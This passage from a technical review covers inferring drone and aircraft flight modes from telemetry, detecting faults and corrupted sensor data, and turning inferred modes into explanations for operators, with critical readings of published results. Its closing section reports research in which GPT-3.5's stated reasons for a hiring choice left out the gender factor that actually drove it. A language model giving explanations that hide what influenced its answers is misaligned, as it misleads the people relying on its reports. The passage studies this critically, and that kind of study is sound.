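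Kong and colleagues also apply the test to a window of several reports. For ten reports with two signals each, the 99.9 percent limit for the sum of the $d^2$ values is 45.3, if successive residuals are independent. A $d^2$ of 5 is unremarkable in a single report, since the true mode produces a larger value 8 percent of the time. Ten such values in a row add up to 50, so the test rejects the mode. Using the window can delay detection by up to two seconds. A higher limit causes fewer false rejections but lets more wrong models pass.

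*Simultaneous Mode, State and Input Set-Valued Observers for Switched Nonlinear Systems* (2021) eliminates modes whose residuals exceed a threshold and returns all the modes that remain compatible with the data, without ranking them.

An engineer can test whether a method recognises unknown modes by removing one mode from its list and running it on flights that contain that mode. The share of that mode's episodes labelled "unknown" shows how well the method would recognise a new mode. Repeating the test for every mode is worthwhile because the method may label an unlisted circle "unknown" but mistake an unlisted descent for a landing.

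### Telling a fault from an unfamiliar mode

An "unknown" result means only that the behaviour fits none of the models. Kabaoglu and Sariel call this an anomaly, a deviation from expected behaviour. The cause may be a fault, an unlisted mode, or a gust stronger than the models allow for.

If the log contains the autopilot's commands, the engineer can check whether the aircraft still responds to them normally, which helps distinguish a fault from an unfamiliar mode. In an unfamiliar mode, the commands follow a different rule, but a commanded roll still produces a roll. If an aileron is stuck, the aircraft's response to the commands changes. *Automatic Real-time Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer, 2019) describes a detector that learns during the flight to predict a measured signal, such as roll, from the commanded one. It raises an alarm when the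 prediction error becomes unusually large. Over 22 real flights, its precision and recall were both 88 percent. It needs some normal flight to learn the relationship, and it may miss faults that develop gradually.

An outside observer who can't see the commands has weaker evidence. An unfamiliar mode should recur in similar situations on other flights and end when the vehicle switches to another mode, whereas a fault such as a jammed rudder usually persists. After a single flight, the observer may only be able to conclude that the behavior is either an unlisted mode or a fault.

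An engineer who knows how a particular fault changes the motion or the readings can give that fault its own filter. *Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Identification Using Multiple Model-based Hybrid Kalman Filter* (2015) does this for faulty sensors in gas turbines. Since a fault can occur in any mode, five modes and three possible faults would need 20 filters, one for each of the five modes without a fault and one for each of the 15 combinations of mode and fault. The result should also list the mode and the fault separately, for example "route following, rudder jammed".

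### Fault detection on the ALFA flights

The ALFA dataset contains recordings of 47 autonomous flights by a model aircraft with a two-metre wingspan, all from one airport near Pittsburgh. The engine lost all power in 23 flights, one or more control surfaces were stuck in 14, and the other 10 had no fault. Keipour and colleagues triggered the faults from the ground, and a safety pilot could take over at any time. The recordings include 66 minutes of normal flight and 13 minutes of flight after a fault. They contain no sensor faults or gradual faults.

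*TGTV* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used these flights to test a detector that also shows which moments and sensors led to an alarm. The detector analyses four-second windows, taken every half second. The researchers held out whole flights for testing. A random split would have made the test almost meaningless, because neighbouring windows share 35 of their 40 samples. One part of the network predicts the flight data and another reconstructs them. The anomaly score rises when the prediction error is large or the reconstruction is improbable.

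To explain an alarm, TGTV divides the window into six equal stretches of about 0.7 seconds. It replaces different combinations of them with data from training windows and recalculates the anomaly score each time. Shapley values then divide the score among the stretches, as they divided a decision among features in the surrogate models. If replacing the last two stretches removes most of the score, they receive most of the credit. TGTV also lists the five sensors that contributed most during the important stretches.

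| Method | AUPRC | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGTV | 0.976 | 90.2% | 92.0% |
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 0.972 | 80.5% | 88.0% |
| Random forest | 0.956 | 72.1% | 82.2% |

Comparing recall alone overstates TGTV's advantage over boosted trees. The two methods rank the windows almost equally well, with AUPRCs that differ by only 0.004. Their F1 and recall imply a precision of about 94 percent for TGTV and 97 percent for LightGBM, and a lower alarm threshold would have raised LightGBM's recall but reduced its precision somewhat. When Wei and colleagues tested a random forest on ALFA, its AUPRC varied by about 0.08 between runs, so the 0.004 difference is not good evidence that one method is better. Half of the flights have the same engine failure, so the overall scores don't show how well TGTV detects the rarer faults.

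A language model then receives the score, the important stretches, the sensors and the flight conditions, and must answer "fault", "normal" or "abstain" and cite its evidence. Its F1 for whole flights was 94.4 percent, compared with 91.0 percent for a numerical rule and 79.4 percent for a language model without this evidence. Three raters gave its explanations 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 on four criteria. But Wang and colleagues did not check whether the important stretches matched the recorded fault times, or whether the listed sensors matched the part that failed. They describe the attributions as associations that can help locate a fault, which is weaker than identifying its cause.

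### Searching a log for a specific problem

Sometimes the vehicle is sound but its software does not do what the recorded mode implies. *Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated PX4 drone that received a pause command and switched its mode to "Hold", but kept flying to the next waypoint. Checking only the mode flag would not have revealed the fault.

Their log analyser uses a language model to look for such contradictions. It starts from a hypothesis about what went wrong, selects the log entries needed to test it and keeps a running summary of the vehicle's state. It skips long stretches when little changes, which cuts calls to the language model by 97 percent. The researchers tested it on 50 simulated logs, half from PX4 and half from ArduPilot. Half of the 50 logs contained a problem.

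| Method | Problems found (of 25) | False alarms (of 25) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log analyser with the hypothesis | 19 | 3 | 0.81 |
| Log analyser without the hypothesis | 18 | 11 | 0.67 |
| Dronlomaly, an anomaly detector from 2022 | 4 | 15 | 0.18 |

The hypothesis hardly changed the number of problems found but greatly reduced false alarms. Dronlomaly uses features of the motion such as velocity and acceleration, so it may miss a drone that ignores a pause command but flies smoothly.

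The test favoured the log analyser because the researchers' own system had already found all 25 problems, and people had confirmed them. The score of 0.81 also applies only to checking a hypothesis, which someone or something must first supply. When the researchers used the system more widely, the analyser raised some false alarms by mistaking normal transitions for lasting failures, although later log entries showed that the action had completed. An investigator who writes down what a hypothesis predicts should therefore include a time limit, as in "the drone is still moving towards the waypoint ten seconds after the pause".

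### Corrupted telemetry

All these methods assume that the telemetry roughly matches what the vehicle is doing. A faulty sensor can make one mode look like another. If the compass freezes at 90 degrees, for example, the log looks like heading hold. A perfectly constant value is suspicious, because real readings scatter by a degree or two.

False position data can be more misleading. Suppose the example drone is flying east in track hold in still air, and someone adds a false northward drift of 5 m/s to its reported position. The effect depends on who receives the false data:

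- If only the observer does, the reported track turns by 14 degrees while the heading stays the same. This looks like heading hold in a crosswind, so the inferred mode is wrong.
- If the autopilot does too, it turns the nose to keep the reported track pointing east. This looks like track hold in a crosswind, so the inferred mode is right, but the drone is really moving south at 5 m/s.

Kabaoglu and Sariel describe three typical patterns in corrupted position estimates: gradual drift, sudden jumps and rapid jitter. Comparing successive positions with the measured speed exposes a jump. A slow, steady drift looks like wind, so exposing it takes a signal with a different source. The causes in this table come from *UAV-SEAD*:

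| Signal | Causes of false readings | Independent signals to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite position | Reflections from buildings, radio interference, false coordinates | Camera-based position, optic flow, radar |
| Camera-based position | Poor light, fast manoeuvres, too few visible features | Satellite position, accelerometers |
| Barometric altitude | Changes in the weather, airflow from rotors | Distance sensor, satellite altitude |
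| Distance to the ground | Water, glass, flying too high for the sensor | Barometer, satellite altitude |

The position that PX4 calculates from all its sensors is not an independent check on satellite position, because the satellite data may already have influenced it.

Such errors are still difficult to detect automatically, as the low scores of Wei and colleagues' classifier for satellite position and altitude suggest. About a third of the classifier's decision power also came from control and actuator signals, which an outside observer rarely has.

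When a comparison shows that a signal is corrupted, the engineer should remove it and infer the mode again from the remaining signals. Those signals may not be enough to tell the modes apart. For example, without reliable position data, heading and airspeed can't show whether a drone with a constant heading is in heading hold or is holding its track in a steady wind, so the result should list both modes.

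## Turning inferred modes into explanations for people

A result such as "return home, 0.90" is enough for a computer program, but an operator also wants to know why the drone turned back and what it will do next. An explanation has to cover both without going beyond what the log supports.

### What people ask robots

For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions from 100 people, only four of whom had ever programmed a robot. Participants watched short videos of household robots or read lists of what a robot had done while its owner was out. They then wrote what they would want to ask the robot and rated the importance of each question from 1 to 5. The researchers sorted the questions into 12 categories and 70 subcategories.

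Questions about the details of what the robot had done were the largest category, at 21.4 percent. Questions about its abilities made up 12.6 percent, questions about how well the task had gone 10.7 percent, and why-questions 9.8 percent. Only 6.1 percent concerned possible problems, such as what the robot would do if it dropped something, but these had the highest average importance, at 4.01. Why-questions averaged 3.58, the second-lowest score, although much of the research on explainable robots focuses on them.

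The questions people asked also depended on what they had seen. They asked for details of what the robot had done in 36 percent of their questions about written lists but only 16 percent of those about videos. Someone following a drone through its telemetry can't see it either, so they will probably ask first what it is doing. The proportions may differ for aircraft and for professional operators. The 24 participants with more experience of robots asked fewer questions about simple facts and more about how the robot would handle problems.

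### From a log to an explanation

A useful explanation of a mode has five parts: the mode, the evidence for it, the likely trigger, the confidence and the alternatives. Suppose the example drone also reports its battery level, and its log contains these entries:

| Time | Heading (degrees) | Airspeed (m/s) | Distance from home (km) | Battery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:06:00 | 90 | 20 | 3.00 | 31 |
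| 14:06:20 | 90 | 20 | 3.40 | 30 |
| 14:06:40 | 273 | 20 | 3.26 | 29 |
| 14:07:00 | 273 | 20 | 2.86 | 28 |
| 14:07:20 | 273 | 20 | 2.46 | 27 |

A bank of filters gives "return home" a probability of 0.90 and "route following" 0.10, because a planned route could also include a leg towards home. Tests on other flights have shown that these probabilities are calibrated. A surrogate tree gives a battery level of 30 percent as the condition for returning. However, of ten earlier returns that began at about this battery level and this far from home, the battery triggered seven and a geofence triggered three. The structured record is then:

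| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Mode | Return home since 14:06:20 |
| Evidence | Heading changed from 90 to 273 degrees, the bearing of home, between 14:06:20 and 14:06:40 and then stayed there; distance from home fell from 3.26 to 2.46 km by 14:07:20 |
| Likely trigger | Battery at 30 percent at 14:06:20 |
| Confidence | Mode 0.90; trigger 0.70 if the mode is right |
| Alternatives | Mode: route following, on a leg towards home. Trigger: geofence |

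An operator could receive a short version:

> Returning home since 14:06:20 (high confidence). Likely reason: battery at 30 percent (medium confidence).

An engineer might need more:

> The drone turned from 90 to 273 degrees after 14:06:20 and has flown straight towards home since 14:06:40. This fits a return home (0.90) better than a route leg in the same direction (0.10). The battery was at 30 percent when the turn began, which matches the limit found on earlier flights. A geofence about 3.4 km from home would also explain the turn, so the geofence settings are worth checking.

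The mode and the trigger need separate confidence levels because they rest on different evidence. If the mode is 90 percent likely and, given that mode, the battery is 70 percent likely to be the trigger, the probability that both are right is 0.90 × 0.70, or 0.63. A single "90 percent" for the whole explanation would make the battery seem a much more certain cause than it is.

The operator may also ask what the drone would have done with more battery left. The surrogate's prediction is wrong if a geofence caused the return, so it should come with the same medium confidence.

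### Templates and expert knowledge

The short version above comes from a template, a fixed sentence with blanks for the mode, time, trigger and confidence. *Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments*, by Gavriilidis, Carreno and colleagues, uses templates to describe an underwater vehicle's plan. One line of the plan contains the action "navigation", the vehicle's name, two waypoints, a start time and a duration. The program turns this line into "auv has started moving from wp0 to wp10", followed by a sentence with the times. If an action fails, the program receives the type of error, the risk to the mission and details such as the affected part, and can report them.

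A template provides the wording of an explanation, but the reasons must come from another source. In *Explain Yourself*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) obtained them from an expert, who watched videos of underwater vehicle missions and explained aloud why the vehicle was behaving as it did. The researchers turned these comments into a decision tree for MIRIAM, a chat interface for underwater vehicles. When an operator asks why the vehicle is doing something, MIRIAM compares the tree with the mission's status and history and lists the reasons that fit. It can also explain why the vehicle is not doing something, such as surfacing for a satellite position.

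Each reason has a confidence level of high (above 80 percent), medium (40 to 80 percent) or low (below 40 percent). If a vehicle spirals upwards, for example, MIRIAM may at first give two reasons with medium confidence: the vehicle is getting a satellite position, or it is moving to a safe depth. Once the vehicle reaches its survey area, MIRIAM gives only the first reason, with high confidence.

The speak-aloud method needs no access to the vehicle's code. The explanations use terms the operators know because the expert came from the same group. But the tree contains the expert's beliefs about the vehicle, so if the expert is wrong about a trigger, every explanation that uses it will be wrong in the same way. An engineer should therefore test the tree against logs or in simulation, like any other surrogate.

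MIRIAM's customers, who included the military and energy companies, preferred templates because their wording does not vary. Informal user feedback suggested that words such as "likely" or "probable" might reduce users' confidence in the system. A label such as "medium confidence" avoids these words but is only useful if operators know what range it covers.

### How many reasons and how much detail

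In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) tested whether operators prefer one reason or several, and whether they prefer brief or detailed reasons. The 21 participants, who all worked with software for underwater vehicles, each watched three mission videos alongside MIRIAM's chat. One group of seven saw all the possible reasons in detail, the second saw only the most likely reason in detail, and the third saw all the reasons in brief. One brief reason was "The vehicle is doing a GPS fix", and the detailed version added when and why.

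After each video, the participants rated the explanations from 1 to 7. A final questionnaire measured their trust in the system.

| Average result | Several detailed reasons | One detailed reason | Several brief reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand how the vehicles work | 5.05 | 4.81 | 5.57 |
| Helped me understand what the vehicles were doing | 5.57 | 5.19 | 6.14 |
| Worth reading | 5.76 | 5.62 | 6.24 |
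| User satisfaction | 5.56 | 5.51 | 6.06 |
| Trust | 76.7% | 68.4% | 72.0% |

Explanations that gave several brief reasons did best on both measures of understanding, and these were the only statistically significant differences. In an earlier study of song recommendations, several detailed reasons had done best. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that their participants, as experts, already knew the details and found them distracting.

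In the second video, the most likely reason changed between the first answer and the second. This hurt the ratings most in the group that saw only one reason, probably because the second answer seemed to contradict the first. Live mode inference has the same problem, since new reports can change the ranking. Listing the alternatives from the start prepares the operator for such a change.

The evidence is limited because each group had only seven people and the statistical tests seem to have pooled their ratings of all three videos. The participants also rated their own understanding, and nobody checked whether they had understood the vehicle.

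Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023) tested this in a larger study, *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*. They analysed responses from 238 members of the public who watched videos of a simulated inspection robot failing its missions. Participants chose the cause of each failure from a list and said how confident they were, then read an explanation and answered again. The explanations varied in whether they included earlier actions and whether they included circumstances such as a low battery.

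Explanations that included the circumstances significantly improved people's answers. Explanations that only listed the robot's actions, such as moving off, slowing down and stopping, didn't improve answers but did make people significantly more confident. A list of inferred modes, such as "route following, turn, return home", is similar, so an operator who sees only the list may feel sure of a cause that nobody has established.

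Part of the benefit of including circumstances comes from the test's design, because the explanation of a battery failure stated that the robot was low on power. The researchers also wrote all the explanations themselves and knew the true causes. An inferred trigger can be wrong, and an explanation that names the wrong trigger would probably mislead people as effectively as a correct one helps them.

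Gavriilidis's thesis, *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents*, compares three styles of explanation:

- A causal explanation gives the trigger: the drone returned because its battery reached 30 percent.
- A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the result: with 40 percent left, the drone would have continued on its route.
- A contrastive explanation compares the behaviour with an alternative: the drone returned instead of landing immediately because its battery was below the limit for returning but above the limit for landing.

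The thesis found that some explanation styles improved users' awareness of the situation more than others. It also compared templates with language models for communicating explanations, and found that both surrogate models and language models approximated the vehicle's autonomy satisfactorily. A contrastive explanation needs the most information, here two limits instead of one, so an observer who has inferred only the return limit should not offer one.

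### Language models that rewrite a structured record

Templates become clumsy when an explanation has to combine many facts. A language model can write more naturally, but it may add or change facts. One solution is for a separate program to establish the facts and for the language model only to rephrase them.

In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) generated robot explanations using an ontology, a formal vocabulary of concepts and relations with rules for drawing conclusions. They recorded 18 runs of a task in which a robot arm and a person inspected a tray of 12 metal cases. For each run, their program stored the total time, the number of inspections and the "cost", which was how often the robot was unsure and needed the person to check.

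Rules then compared the runs in pairs, labeling the run with the lower cost "cheaper", for instance. A value counted as typical if it fell within the narrowest range that contained at least 68 percent of the runs, and a run was typical only if all three of its values were typical. Another program listed these facts in stiff, repetitive sentences. Finally, a language model with 20 billion parameters rewrote the list, with instructions to make it shorter and easier to read while keeping its meaning.

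The 18 runs gave 153 pairs, and the researchers tested each pair at three levels of detail. Readability here means the Flesch score, which is higher for text with shorter words and sentences.

| Level of detail | Words before | Words after | Readability before | Readability after | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28 | 19 | 87 | 86 | 0.71 |
| Medium | 742 | 105 | 68 | 81 | 0.87 |
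| High | 1,789 | 132 | 48 | 85 | 0.79 |

At the highest level of detail, the original explanation would take about 12 minutes to read aloud, and the rewrite would take less than one. However, one rewrite failed, with 941 words and a readability score of −147. The researchers recommend inspecting the explanations for each new use. Generating an explanation took roughly 10 to 20 seconds, which is acceptable after a mission but slow for a live conversation.

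The similarity score compares how often each word occurs and ignores word order, so it does not show that the rewritten explanations are true. For example, "run A is faster than run B" and "run B is faster than run A" get a perfect score of 1. A language model could also swap "return home" and "route following" in a list of probabilities for the drone without lowering the score. A simple program could catch such errors by extracting every mode, time and number from the new text and comparing them with the record. The study had no human readers, so it also does not show whether people understood the shorter versions better.

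### FlightLLM and hard landings

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a larger role. Their system, FlightLLM, decides from recorded flight data whether an Airbus A320 landed hard, and explains why. They defined a hard landing as a vertical acceleration of at least 1.5 g. The dataset contains 704 real flights, 282 of them with hard landings.

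FlightLLM summarises roughly the last 30 seconds before touchdown in features such as the time from a height of 20 feet to touchdown. Language models handle raw numbers poorly, so the system adds a verbal label based on how each value compares with other flights, such as "extremely high" for the top 5 percent. It also gives the model the prediction of CatBoost, a boosted decision tree classifier, along with the most similar normal landing and the most similar hard one. The language model then classifies the flight, explains the classification and describes what would have made the landing normal.

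| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlightLLM with a DeepSeek model | 81.6% | 85.7% | 64.3% | 73.5% |
| Without verbal labels | 76.6% | 67.2% | 80.4% | 73.2% |
| Without the CatBoost prediction | 75.2% | 75.6% | 55.4% | 63.9% |
| Without similar flights | 73.8% | 63.0% | 82.1% | 71.3% |
| SDTAN, an earlier neural network | 80.1% | 73.3% | 78.6% | 75.9% |

These percentages are consistent with a test set of 141 flights, including 56 hard landings. If so, FlightLLM classified only two more flights correctly than SDTAN, and it missed 20 hard landings while SDTAN missed 12. Removing the CatBoost prediction lowered F1 the most, but the comparison does not include CatBoost on its own, so it is unclear how much the language model adds to the classification.

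The explanations matter more, since the flight recorder already measures the acceleration that defines a hard landing. FlightLLM's explanation for one such landing was that the pilot had probably raised the nose too late, because the aircraft took only 2.25 seconds to descend from 20 feet to touchdown and the pitch commands changed abruptly. The recorded curves supported this, as the nose came up later than in 95 percent of normal flights.

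Xu and colleagues checked this one explanation in detail. They also found that three language models all gave the most weight to vertical speed, pitch and timing. This agreement is weak evidence because the system gives each model the same kind of feature descriptions and the same CatBoost predictions.

FlightLLM also suggested that the landing might have been normal if the last 20 feet had taken more than 3.5 seconds. But the pilot can't control that time separately from the descent rate. Falling 20 feet in 2.25 seconds means an average descent of 533 feet per minute, and taking 3.5 seconds means 343, so the suggestion only says that a slower descent would have led to a softer landing. The advice to begin raising the nose earlier is more useful, but only a simulation could show whether that would have been enough on this flight.

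### Explanations that the log does not support

Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without access to a robot's logs may invent answers. Access reduces this risk but does not remove it. The same FlightLLM explanation mislabels the largest sideways component of the wind, 12.18 knots, as the maximum wind speed. The total wind could have been much stronger if it came mostly from ahead, and a reader could not detect the mistake from the wording.

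An engineer can find such errors by splitting an explanation into claims and linking each one to a signal and a time span. Suppose a language model reads the drone's log and writes: "The drone turned back at 14:06:20 because its battery was low after flying into a headwind."

| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The drone turned back at 14:06:20 | Heading and distance from home, 14:06:20 to 14:07:20 | Supported |
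| The battery was low | Battery level at 14:06:20 | Supported: 30 percent, the known limit |
| The low battery caused the return | Ten earlier returns; nothing in this log | Likely, but a geofence is possible |
| The drone had flown into a headwind | Airspeed and distance, 14:06:00 to 14:06:20 | Contradicted for this period |

The log shows that the drone covered 400 m in those 20 seconds, exactly the distance it would cover in still air at an airspeed of 20 m/s, so it had no headwind during that time. A claim about earlier wind would need evidence from the earlier part of the log. The engineer should delete even a plausible claim if no signal supports it.

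The next check is to change a signal and see whether the explanation changes. The engineer makes a copy of the log in which the battery falls from 61 to 57 percent instead of from 31 to 27, and asks the language model for a new explanation. If it still gives a low battery as the reason, the explanation does not depend on the battery data. The engineer should also change something irrelevant, such as the drone's name, and check that the explanation stays the same. Each version needs several attempts because the model's answers can vary.

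This check tests only the program that writes the explanation. To check whether the explanations are right about the vehicle, the engineer has to compare them with known triggers. In a simulator, the engineer could cause 50 returns with a low battery and 50 with a lost control link, then count how often the explanation gives the right trigger. Some of the lost-link flights should have a battery level just above the limit, since otherwise a program could score well by giving low battery as the trigger whenever the charge is fairly low. Real flights in which an operator ordered the return are also useful if the program has no access to the command, because they test whether it answers "operator command or unknown" rather than making a confident guess.

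### What research on faithfulness establishes

Researchers call a language model's explanation faithful if it reflects what actually influenced the model's answer. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a man and a woman. It preferred the woman 74 percent of the time, and its explanations mentioned age, skills and character. When the researchers swapped the applicants' genders and left everything else the same, it preferred the other applicant, now a woman, 70 percent of the time, but none of its explanations mentioned gender.

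Matton and colleagues measure faithfulness by comparing two numbers for each piece of information in the question. The first is how much the model's answers change when that information changes. The second is how often the explanations present it as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two:

$$F = \operatorname{corr}(\text{actual effect},\ \text{stated effect}).$$

Suppose a language model names a drone's mode. Changing the battery level, the link status and the distance from home has effects of 0.1, 1.2 and 0 on its answers, but its explanations mention these signals 90, 20 and 10 percent of the time. The correlation between the effects and the mention rates is −0.33, because the explanations mostly mention the battery while the answers depend mostly on the link. Three signals are too few for a reliable correlation, so Matton and colleagues combine information from many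 questions.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a simpler test, which adds one detail to the input and checks whether the explanation mentions that detail if, and only if, it changes the decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures whether an explanation helps a second model predict the first model's answers to similar questions. For example, if the second model is right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 80 percent with it, the gain is 10 percentage points. The paper found that such explanations help.

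Larger models also seem to explain themselves more faithfully. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change, then tested whether the answer changed. The success rate was about 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in model size.

These tests all compare an explanation with the language model's own answer, and none of them examines a vehicle. Suppose a model concludes from a low battery reading that the drone is returning because of its battery. If it reports this reasoning accurately, the explanation is faithful, even if a geofence caused the return. A model might also identify a return from the mission's file name and then cite the change in heading, which would correctly describe the drone's behaviour but not how the model recognised it.

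Faithfulness matters most when the language model chooses the mode or classifies the event, as in FlightLLM, because the stated reasons then help an engineer judge whether the answer will hold on other flights. If a bank of filters has already chosen the mode and the language model only rewrites the record, checking that the text matches the record is more important.
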